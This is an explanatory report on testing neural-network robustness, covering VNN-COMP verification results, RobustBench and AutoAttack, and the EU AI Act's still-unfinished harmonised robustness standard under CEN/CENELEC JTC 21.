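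A program scores 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for running out of time or giving no verdict, and −150 for an incorrect result. One error therefore cancels fifteen correct answers, and a program raises its expected score by guessing only if the guess has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best program gets 100, and add up each program's rescaled scores.

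VNN-COMP's organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If one program returns a proof and another a counterexample, they run the counterexample through the network and accept it if it violates the property. This rule is sensible, but a false proof goes unpenalised unless a competing program finds the counterexample.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026. The program, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. In 2025 it settled 2,575 instances on the main track, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%. The increase doesn't measure progress, because the main track grew from 16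 benchmarks to 24. Both years' reports propose adding benchmarks designed for comparing results from one year to the next.

Nearly a third of the instances used to calculate the 94% come from one sentence-classification benchmark, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). α,β-CROWN settled all of these instances, and its share of the remaining ones is 91%. Results on the image benchmarks vary widely.

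| Pictures and permitted changes | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, from one pixel changed to all of them | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, every pixel | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100, every pixel | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Indoor scenes, tiny camera movements | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
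| German traffic signs, every pixel | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 with vision transformers, every pixel | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

These are α,β-CROWN's results for 2026, as Ladner and colleagues report them. A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The program proved every property it was given for VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters, but failed to settle more than a third of the instances on transformers some two thousand times smaller, even though their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. Transformers contain operations that straight lines approximate poorly. Researchers at George Mason University made a related point with Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more neurons of unsettled sign while computing exactly the same outputs. The rewritten network is harder to verify but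 no less robust.

The shares also depend on how the proposers chose the instances. For CIFAR-100, they removed pictures that a basic version of their method could already verify. For the transformers, they removed those pictures and any that a strong attack could break. The 61.5% is therefore not the proportion of pictures on which such networks are provably robust.

Verification programs have become faster on the older problems. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first tried to verify them, some of the 186 instances took days and others never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

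Vibecheck, the surprise runner-up, settled 3,108 instances without a penalty. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. SuperSimple, an entry kept basic on purpose, runs a standard attack and then a quick calculation of bounds, with no splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. In this competition, simple methods were enough to find most counterexamples, and more elaborate methods helped mainly with proofs.

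### What an unsettled instance costs

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the organisers, contributed six networks trained to make proofs possible. He had run the program α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the narrower of two networks classified 83.5% of pictures correctly, and the program proved robustness for 66.0% and ran out of time on 6.6%. The wider network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the program proved robustness for only 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%.

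The data don't establish that the narrower network is more robust. If every unsettled picture were robust, the figures would be 72.6% for the narrower network and 74.6% for the wider one. So the wider network's share lies anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, which includes the narrower network's entire range.

The timeouts on the wider network's 1,433 unsettled pictures also took about 16.6 days of running time in total. A network's maker would have to redo the proofs after every update. With that much computation needed, a maker might well verify only a sample of pictures, and would then have to rely on statistical estimates from that sample for the rest.

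### False proofs and borderline counterexamples

A faulty verifier can produce a false proof. In 2026 the VNN-COMP organisers recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, none for Vibecheck, 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 for Agate, which came last. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they give only an upper limit on the number of false proofs detected. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

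Undetected false proofs are more worrying. On the vision transformer benchmark, the program ACT returned "proved" for all 200 instances and scored the full 100 points, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and scored 61.5. ACT settled only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances, against 80% for α,β-CROWN, and came tenth overall, though it may have an excellent method for transformers. The proposers had already removed pictures with known counterexamples, so a program that always returned "proved" would have scored just as well unless a rival found a new counterexample. They warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

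Two other benchmarks address the problem directly. SAT ReLU turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, half with counterexamples and half without. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. α,β-CROWN found 45, but SuperSimple's attack found none, so relying on that attack alone would have made networks with dozens of known counterexamples appear robust.

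In the longer term, the organisers want each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check, as some tools for verifying ordinary software do. This seems the right remedy, particularly now that an AI assistant can write a competitive verifier in two months, because a small checker is much easier to inspect than the large verifier that found the proof.

In 2025 the VNN-COMP organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. They published two sets of results. In the first, a counterexample had to break the property exactly when they reran it. In the second, they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, which turned 433 "proved" answers from correct to incorrect. Of these, 382 came from SobolBox, which searches by sampling and doesn't produce strict proofs, and the other 51 came from four ordinary verifiers.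 Two programs also swapped places in the ranking.

Those 51 proofs may still have been correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that loosening the limits changes the problem, so one program can correctly prove the original property while another finds an altered picture that violates the looser one. The 2026 rules therefore require the altered picture to stay exactly within the stated limits, and the organisers test it with fixed software versions. If the output misses the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, the program still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to mark a rival's proof as wrong.

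This makes the competition fairer, but a product has the same problem and no organizers to settle it. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while a camera's chip rounds at every step, as the tomato sorter's chip did when it turned 100.4 into 100. A proof with a wide margin will probably still hold after rounding, but one with a margin of a millionth may not. A maker who intends to rely on proofs should therefore record the margins and the hardware along with the verdicts.

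### RobustBench and AutoAttack

Verifiers still cannot handle many of the classifiers that people want to use. Attacks can be run on these classifiers because they only require running the network and, usually, calculating its gradient, which describes how the scores respond to a small change in each pixel. The basic attack changes every pixel slightly in the direction that most lowers the correct class's score, then brings any pixel that has moved by more than ε back within that limit. It repeats this until the label changes or it reaches a maximum number of steps.

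Early results in this field were hard to compare. *RoBIC* (2021), the paper on a rival benchmark, describes an endless arms race between defences and attacks in which hardly any two papers reported the same statistics for the same attack, model and images. An attack's strength depends heavily on its many settings, which papers rarely stated. A researcher could make a defence look strong, perhaps unintentionally, by testing it against a weak attack.

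RobustBench, which dates from 2020, tests classifiers with a fixed attack and has separate leaderboards for different threat models. One lets the attacker change every pixel by at most ε. Another limits the total size of the change, measured as a straight-line distance, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. A third has no attacker and uses common corruptions such as blur and artificial fog.

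For the two kinds that involve an attack, RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with preset parameters. Three follow gradients in different ways. The fourth changes random square patches and keeps the changes that lower the correct class's lead, without using gradients. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly at first and all four attacks fail. Using several attacks helps because a defence that happens to make one fail may not affect another.

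Carlini's *Initial Query* includes a copy of the RobustBench leaderboard from about 2024, pasted into a question for testing language models. The top classifier labelled 93.27% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and 71.07% under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. The runner-up was within half a point on both measures, and both classifiers had trained on 50 million additional synthetic pictures. The record has probably risen since.

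Under attack, the top classifier's error rate rises from 6.7% to 28.9%. This is a strong research result, since an undefended network gets almost nothing right under such an attack. But it isn't good enough for security, because an attacker who can choose among pictures will pick one from the 28.9% that the classifier gets wrong.

Defences also reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. RobustBench ranks only classifiers built to be robust, so it doesn't show how much accuracy they lose. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds ordinary networks for comparison. It finds that the gap is smaller for recent robust models than for early ones but still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100. Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off is inherent or a result of imperfect training.

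Provable robustness requires giving up even more accuracy. At the same ε of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the better of Kaulen's two networks had a provable accuracy of 35.5% and an ordinary accuracy of 57.2%. Someone choosing a classifier can have one that stayed correct on 71% of pictures under four attacks, or one that stays correct on about 35% under any attack within ε, assuming the verifier is sound. Timeouts explain little of the difference, since they affected only 1.3% of pictures. Training a network so that its bounds stay tight seems to reduce its accuracy a great deal.

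### How published defences failed

AutoAttack was a response to years in which researchers published defences with impressive results, only for others to break them within months. Many of these defences had disrupted the attacks used to test them without making the network more robust.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels before passing it to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the basic attack has no direction to follow. Robust accuracy looks excellent, but a larger change, still within ε, can push a pixel to the next level. An attacker who knows about the rounding can mount an adaptive attack by calculating the gradient as though the rounding weren't there, following it, and then checking the resulting picture against the full system.

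Tramèr and co-authors attacked thirteen such defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and circumvented all of them. The result was more troubling because the defences had all appeared at leading machine-learning conferences, and their inventors had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and co-authors found that no single strategy would have worked against every defence. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each must be tuned to its defence.

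That conclusion is a problem for a leaderboard that uses an automatic attack. RobustBench partly addresses it by trying to exclude defences that only make gradients useless, for instance by adding randomness. A standard attack is a much fairer test of the remaining defences, which are mostly networks trained on attacked images. The resulting score is still an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower it.

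The RobustBench leaderboard lists each model's AutoAttack score beside its best known robust accuracy, which can be lower if someone has found a stronger attack. It also flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. RobustBench distributes many of the trained networks, so outsiders can attack them without rebuilding them. Researchers working on language-model agents have since also come to distrust a defence until someone has attacked it adaptively.

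### Who changes the rules

VNN-COMP runs annually, so its rules can change faster than an ISO standard is likely to. In 2026, participants discussed the rules in public from March and settled them in May, and anyone could propose benchmarks from April to June. A benchmark joins the main track if at least half of the participants vote for it. VNN-COMP raised the penalty for errors after 2022, dropped the bonus for speed, and changed its test for counterexamples within a year of the problem with rounding.

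The speed comes partly from letting contestants run much of the process. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 main-track benchmarks in 2026, one of them with outside collaborators. There is no sign of cheating, and other programs outscored the team's on three of its own benchmarks. Few people other than the contestants know enough to write good benchmarks. But a regulator using the results to approve products would need someone independent to set the benchmarks.

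Unlike VNN-COMP, RobustBench has no fixed schedule. In the project's FAQ, its maintainers offer to add any better attack or adaptive evaluation that complements the standard ones. They also accept classifiers with proofs of robustness. A new attack can therefore lower the score of an unchanged network, which is a reason to verify that network again. But this process depends on volunteers, and the top entries attract more attackers than lower-ranked ones.

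Neither VNN-COMP nor RobustBench sets a pass mark or derives ε from a study of conditions in use. On RobustBench, ε is largely a convention. In VNN-COMP, proposers often tune it for difficulty. In a benchmark on power grids, for example, the designers adjusted the permitted changes according to whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. This makes for a good contest, but a maker who copies such an ε into a product's requirements has no reason to think that it matches the conditions in which the product will be used.

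### What a pass leaves out

The limit on each pixel is a poor match for what people would call a small change. Shifting a photograph of a black-and-white fence sideways by one pixel may change the values along every edge by 255 levels, though nobody would notice the difference. Slightly brighter sunshine can raise every pixel by 20 levels. A proof for ε = 8/255 covers neither change, because it only covers changes of up to 8 levels per pixel.

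The traffic-sign networks in VNN-COMP were trained on German signs and then tested on Belgian and Chinese ones, using only the types of sign that also appear in the German collection. One network classified 96.5% of the German signs correctly, 88.2% of the Belgian and 81.5% of the Chinese. This drop came from ordinary distribution shift, without an attacker, and proofs about small pixel changes to German photographs would not have predicted it.

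Researchers have also tried to prove robustness to more realistic changes. The benchmark with indoor scenes covers camera movements, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 instances. But these movements are far smaller than the shaking of a robot's camera. Examples include a shift of 0.01 millimetres along one axis and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark covers handwritten digits that slant to one side. Its designers trained a second network to generate the slanted digits, attached it to the classifier and verified the pair. Several programs settled all 72 instances. The results hold for the slants that the second network can produce, and someone still has to check whether real handwriting looks like that.

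Robustness to weather is even harder to verify. RobustBench's corruption leaderboards include artificial fog and snow, but these come from a fixed list of effects that developers can study in advance. The leaderboards test samples of these effects without searching for the worst case, and a new camera or a dirty lens may produce an effect that isn't on the list. Neither benchmark measures how a classifier performs once it is in use. Their makers discovered the rounding problem only because they ran the same files on different machines.

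### The case for a narrow property

Researchers who work on proofs can accept these criticisms and still defend their work, and their best examples are networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so a proof can cover a whole region of encounters rather than only cases close to one recorded example. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment company, contributed networks that estimate how much life a mechanical part has left. Some of the properties it wants are engineering requirements, for instance that the estimate must lie in a given range when certain readings do. The company says that certification authorities require strong evidence for safety-critical functions and that it hopes to bring verification researchers closer to its industry. For networks like these, a narrow property may be most of what an engineer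 wants to know.

The argument is weaker for photographs but still has some merit. A fixed property lets researchers compare results, which they could not do when everyone chose their own attack. A valid proof also still holds when new attacks appear, as long as the network and its arithmetic stay the same. Failing a benchmark is informative even when passing it would not be. The 36 counterexamples for traffic signs came from only 45 instances, and some of those instances allowed each pixel to change by just a few levels. A maker who got that result would have good reason to fix the network before paying for tests in fog.

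## The EU's AI Act and its unfinished robustness standard

Entering VNN-COMP or publishing a score on RobustBench is voluntary, but the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, makes robustness a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, and only for those. Some are parts of products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as certain machines and medical devices. Others are used for purposes that the Act lists, for example in recruitment, education or policing. The Act sets no robustness test or threshold. The EU left the details to its standards bodies, whose project on robustness dates only from August 2026.

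Ranking emergency calls by urgency is one of the listed uses. If a company sells a program that listens to calls and ranks them, the company is the "provider" under the Act, and an ambulance service that uses the program is the "deployer".

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life cycle. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. For the call-ranking program, these could include a dropped connection, a mistyped postcode or a caller who is shouting. Back-up arrangements count towards robustness, so the provider could send every call straight to a dispatcher when the program fails.

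The Act uses terms differently from machine-learning researchers, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) aims to bridge that gap. Researchers usually count resistance to attack as a kind of robustness, but the Act puts attacks under cybersecurity, including adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a system err. A good score under AutoAttack would therefore be evidence mainly that a system meets the Act's cybersecurity requirement.

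Article 15 has an additional rule for systems that keep learning after release. Providers must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. Suppose a program ranks emergency calls for an ambulance service, and two districts each have 100 real emergencies a month. The program ranks 20 of those in the second district too low, so no ambulance goes and the records show only 80 emergencies there. If the program learns from these records and each new version misses another fifth, the recorded number falls to 64 and then to 51. The program's accuracy could look fine throughout if it is measured against the same records, because they leave out the emergencies it missed.

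The Act doesn't define an "appropriate" level of robustness. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies that specialise in them. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Act leaves open what counts as an appropriate benchmark and who should maintain it. For now, the provider picks the threshold. Article 13 requires the provider to state in the instructions for use the level of robustness it tested for and circumstances that could affect that level. An ambulance service can use these statements to compare two products if their makers ran similar tests.

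### Duties after release

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after release. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on performance over the system's lifetime, and use this data to evaluate whether the system still complies. The provider writes its own monitoring plan, which should be proportionate to the risks. The article sets no interval for repeating a robustness test.

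Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. In the text adopted in 2024, the deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes. If the program ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint and the patient dies, the company has to report it. The company probably doesn't have to report a thousand bad rankings that dispatchers notice and correct, although an engineer would learn more about robustness from those corrections than from a single death.

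A system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the company adapts its program to rank calls to the fire brigade, the purpose has changed. But suppose the company retrains the program on last year's calls, and the new version misses 3% of urgent calls from noisy streets, where the old one missed 2%. Because no standard sets a threshold, the company has to decide for itself whether catching 97% is still appropriate, and therefore whether the change affects compliance and requires a new assessment.

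The definition covers only changes to the system. If callers' phones change, or a researcher publishes a new attack, the program stays the same and the company needs no new assessment. It should notice such problems through monitoring, and Article 20 obliges it to correct a system that no longer complies. A provider can describe future changes in its first assessment, and a system that keeps learning needs no new assessment if it changes only as described.

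CEN's draft standard on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, adds some technical detail to these duties. It requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, including those that may indicate a substantial modification or help with monitoring after release. Examples include changes in sensor readings and in prediction accuracy, both of which could reveal drift. The logs should also let an authority verify that the system was still operating in line with the version that went on sale. The logs would be good evidence for a new robustness check, but someone still has to decide how far accuracy may fall before the provider must run one.

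### How a standard acquires legal force

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission. The Commission first requested AI standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced that request with an amended one in 2025. The request covers ten subjects, and the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, lists accuracy and robustness separately among them. The request leaves out the Act's obligations for general-purpose models, which have a voluntary code of practice.

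Experts in JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, then write a draft. They join through their national standards bodies. In February 2026, seven Commission officials were registered as observers and counsellors. They attend meetings and explain the law, but don't vote or draft.

The draft next goes to public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body and the national members vote on it. The committee then revises the text, the members hold a formal vote on the final version, and CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish it.

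A published standard has no special legal effect until the Commission reviews it, finds it satisfactory, and cites it in the Official Journal. The citation creates the presumption of conformity, so an authority that disagrees has to prove that a system doesn't comply. If Parliament or a member state later objects, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

The presumption is valuable to the call-ranking company, which carries out its own conformity assessment, as do the providers of most systems with a listed use. A cited standard would be the main outside constraint on its choice of tests. Providers of biometric systems, however, can assess their own systems only if they apply cited standards or an official substitute in full. Otherwise an outside body must carry out the assessment.

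The European Commission described its criteria for reviewing standards in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the competence of the company that makes it. When the Commission checked all the draft AI standards in February 2025, its main criticisms concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

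These criteria make it hard to adopt an international standard unchanged. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI, as a basis for the Act's quality management rules, partly because its concept of risk differs from the Act's. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), by the Commission's research service, the JRC, explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The JRC expects European standards to build on ISO/IEC's techniques for robustness. But the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 lets a maker choose any threshold it can justify, so it would probably have difficulty meeting the criterion about arbitrary choices.

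### What happened to the robustness draft

JTC 21 originally planned to cover five of the ten subjects in one document. *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, a call for experts from the EU-funded project StandICT.eu, lists them as logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of this work to 20 March 2024. Later that year JTC 21 declined to develop the document jointly with ISO/IEC, which gave it more control over the text but also more to agree on. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which follows the committee's work closely, attributes the decision to the specificities of the European context.

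In May 2025, DIN listed accuracy and robustness together as a separate part, prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). A comment period on the draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025) from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. The working group dealt with the remaining change requests on 28 and 30 January. In February, ETUC reported that the text was about to go to the Commission, the last step before public enquiry.

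JTC 21 then rearranged the series. In March, ISS listed transparency and human oversight together as Part 3. By July, JTC 21 had separated these too. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg, gave Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight, with no part on accuracy or robustness. On 4 August 2026, DIN opened a project for Part 4, on accuracy, and another for Part 5, on robustness. The latest record for Part 5 contains a start date and a working group but no draft.

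These records don't include a reason for the split. One likely reason is that separate parts can move at different speeds, and logging did go to enquiry in May without waiting for the others. That doesn't explain why a joint draft that looked nearly ready in February fell to the back of the queue. The Commission was due to review it then and may have asked for substantial changes, but this is a guess. The new project number need not mean that the experts have started again, and they presumably still have the joint draft.

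The renumbering can mislead readers. A non-binding guide to robustness from AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI, singles out prEN 18229-2 as a reference under development, but that number now belongs to the part on transparency. The DIN record for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with a summary about transparency.

### The standards further ahead

| Subject | Number | Latest recorded stage |
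|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published by July 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from May 2026; German comments closed on 15 July |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German enquiry from 7 August to 7 October 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | German draft dated January 2027 |
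| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project opened on 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project opened on 4 August 2026 |

Work on the robustness and accuracy standards is furthest behind. The cybersecurity draft is well ahead, and CEN says it covers measures against adversarial examples and attempts to corrupt a system's training data. Europe may therefore have a standard for protecting the call-ranking program from deliberate attacks before it has one for making the program cope with shouting callers and bad telephone lines.

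The standard on quality management covers how a provider organises its work, including monitoring after release. Its enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments. The draft failed because too few national members were in favour and it had too little support once votes were weighted by population. The editor proposed an answer to every comment, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to settle the disputed ones. The standard was published by July.

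This took about nine months from the start of its enquiry to publication. At the same pace, Part 5 would have to enter enquiry by about March 2027 to be published before the first high-risk duties apply that December. That would leave no time for the Commission's review or for companies to run the tests.

### Skipping the final vote

JTC 21 missed the original deadline of 30 April 2025 for completing all the standards. That month, ETUC expected the drafts to reach public enquiry over the summer, but most did not. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

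CEN and CENELEC announced the details in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. If a draft passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote. JTC 21 would address comments from the enquiry in the next edition, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

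CEN-CENELEC justifies the measures, which are meant to be temporary, by saying that the Act urgently needs standards and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. This is reasonable as far as voting is concerned, because national members still vote on the draft at the enquiry.

The serious objection to the shortcut is that it can leave known mistakes in the first edition. Suppose an expert points out during the enquiry that the robustness draft would let a provider test only on clear recordings, and everyone agrees that this is a mistake. The committee could normally fix it before the final vote, but under the shortcut the first edition would be published with the mistake in it. If the Commission cites that edition, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the law. The Commission could refuse to cite it, but then the shortcut would have saved no time. The quality-management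 draft received 1,288 comments, which shows how much may need fixing at this stage. That draft failed its enquiry, so the shortcut wasn't available, but if it had passed, the committee could have left those comments for a second edition.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

A separate dispute concerns who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate JTC 21 and that the public cannot find out whom its experts work for. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025, three weeks before the decision about the formal vote. The group wants the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and ensure that consultants name their clients. It also wants public access to the committee's minutes and working documents. It relies on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016),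 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

The Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, so the 2024 ruling doesn't give access to drafts or minutes. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own rules. The Commission also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude companies that make AI systems, whose expertise the committee needs.

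That last argument is sound, but it answers only part of the complaint. Publishing an expert's employer wouldn't exclude anybody.

The Commission also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. According to ETUC's newsletter, 146 of 195 eligible participants answered, and the sample may not be representative. The smallest possible majority of respondents, 74, would be only 38% of the whole committee if the 49 who didn't answer all came from industry. An "independent" may also be a consultant with industrial clients, and the complainant wants to know whether that is the case.

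The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied either. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work, but found that important issues remained, particularly about transparency. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission can legally require more openness.

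Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to correct the robustness standard. Anyone can send RobustBench a stronger attack, and its maintainers can add it. But outside researchers who know how robustness tests go wrong won't see JTC 21's draft until the enquiry. If the committee then uses the shortcut, the researchers' corrections will have to wait for the second edition.

### The postponement and the fallback

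Under the original Act, the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems with a listed use and in August 2027 for systems inside regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the first date. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

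Some delay was hard to avoid because the standards were unfinished. Without it, the call-ranking company would have had to prove an appropriate level of robustness in August 2026, two days before DIN opened the project to explain how to do so. But the delay also postpones providers' duty to report serious incidents under the Act, and until that duty applies, authorities won't learn from those reports which robustness tests missed something important.

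Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications itself if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver something that doesn't meet its request, and if it doesn't expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. Following the specifications creates the same presumption of conformity as following a cited standard. A provider that doesn't follow them has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission withdraws the specifications once it cites a standard that covers the same requirements.

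In February 2026 the Commission was not planning to adopt common specifications, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It also said it might publish guidance to fill the gap. Guidance would help the company design its tests but would not create a presumption of conformity. Adopting common specifications would be faster than waiting for a consensus, and the Commission says it has the technical staff to judge standards. But writing a robustness test is harder than judging one, and most people with experience of running such tests work outside the Commission.

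### One standard or many

Tamponi and colleagues argue that even a finished standard will fall short if it covers every sector at once. In their view, what must stay stable, and against which disturbances, depends on the use, the data and the type of model. A general standard cannot account for these differences, so it either stays abstract or prescribes tests that are wrong for many systems. If it stays abstract, providers interpret it to suit themselves and comply only superficially.

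They also argue that the Commission's request supports their position. The Commission asked for verifiable technical specifications and, where relevant, for rules specific to particular uses. Where a standard cannot cover every use, it should at least offer a range of technical options and guidance on choosing between them.

They propose a general standard that would supply principles and terminology. Below it, each sector would have its own standard, listing likely perturbations, their causes and possible countermeasures at each stage of a system's life. The standards bodies would also maintain a continually updated repository of recommended tests and benchmarks, to which providers could add methods and experience. The repository would also cover sandboxes, where companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision.

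The JRC prefers a small number of requirements that apply across sectors. It allows sector rules "when necessary", a milder condition than the "strictly necessary" that Tamponi and colleagues attribute to it. It expects general standards to refer to other documents for details about particular types of system. The JRC concedes that no standard can prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. It wants the general standard to specify how a provider chooses its measures and the conditions under which it tests them.

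There are good reasons to prefer this. Every provider and authority would use the same procedure, and it would cover systems with unusual uses that don't fit any one sector. It would also be less work for the committee. JTC 21 has not finished one general robustness standard in more than two years, so it seems unlikely to finish separate ones for health, education, employment and policing before 2028.

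Tamponi and colleagues also underestimate how precise a general rule can be. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 lacks rules on reporting uncertainty and on retesting after a serious incident. Such rules would be precise and would suit any sector.

But a general rule can only require a list of foreseeable conditions. It will not specify that the call-ranking company must test its program on people who are shouting, crying or whispering. A company that forgets whispering could have an orderly file and a justified threshold, and its program could still miss a caller who is hiding from a burglar. People who run emergency services would think of whispering at once, so a list written for their sector would improve the test. They could also judge how many urgent calls a program may miss, which a general committee cannot.

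The official descriptions suggest that JTC 21 is moving away from this. In 2024 and 2025, the summary of the framework said the framework would include "a method to contextualize" its general requirements to particular domains or applications. By February 2026, ETUC's description of the joint draft no longer mentioned such a method. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summarizes the new accuracy part as "not specific to any particular sector". Summaries are weak evidence about the full text, and the method may still be in the draft.

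The living repository is the weakest part of the proposal, because it cannot easily have legal force. The presumption of conformity applies to an edition that the Commission has reviewed and cited, and the Commission can't review a collection that changes every month. Tamponi and colleagues accept that contributions would be for information only. Companies would then have little reason to share their failures, and some reason to recommend tests that their own products pass. Similar collections also tend to become outdated. Tamponi and colleagues say this has happened to the catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

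A general standard could require each provider to consult the repository and to justify in writing any relevant test it left out. The call-ranking company could still decide not to test for whispering, but it would have to record its reasons, which an authority could read after an incident. JTC 21 could add that requirement to Part 5 now, without waiting for any sector standards.

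## Medical devices that are updated after approval

Under the AI Act, changes a provider describes in its first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, has a similar but much more detailed arrangement. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That rule suits a hip implant, but the maker of a program that reads X-rays may want to retrain it every few months. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker can get future changes authorised in advance, along with the tests each one must pass.

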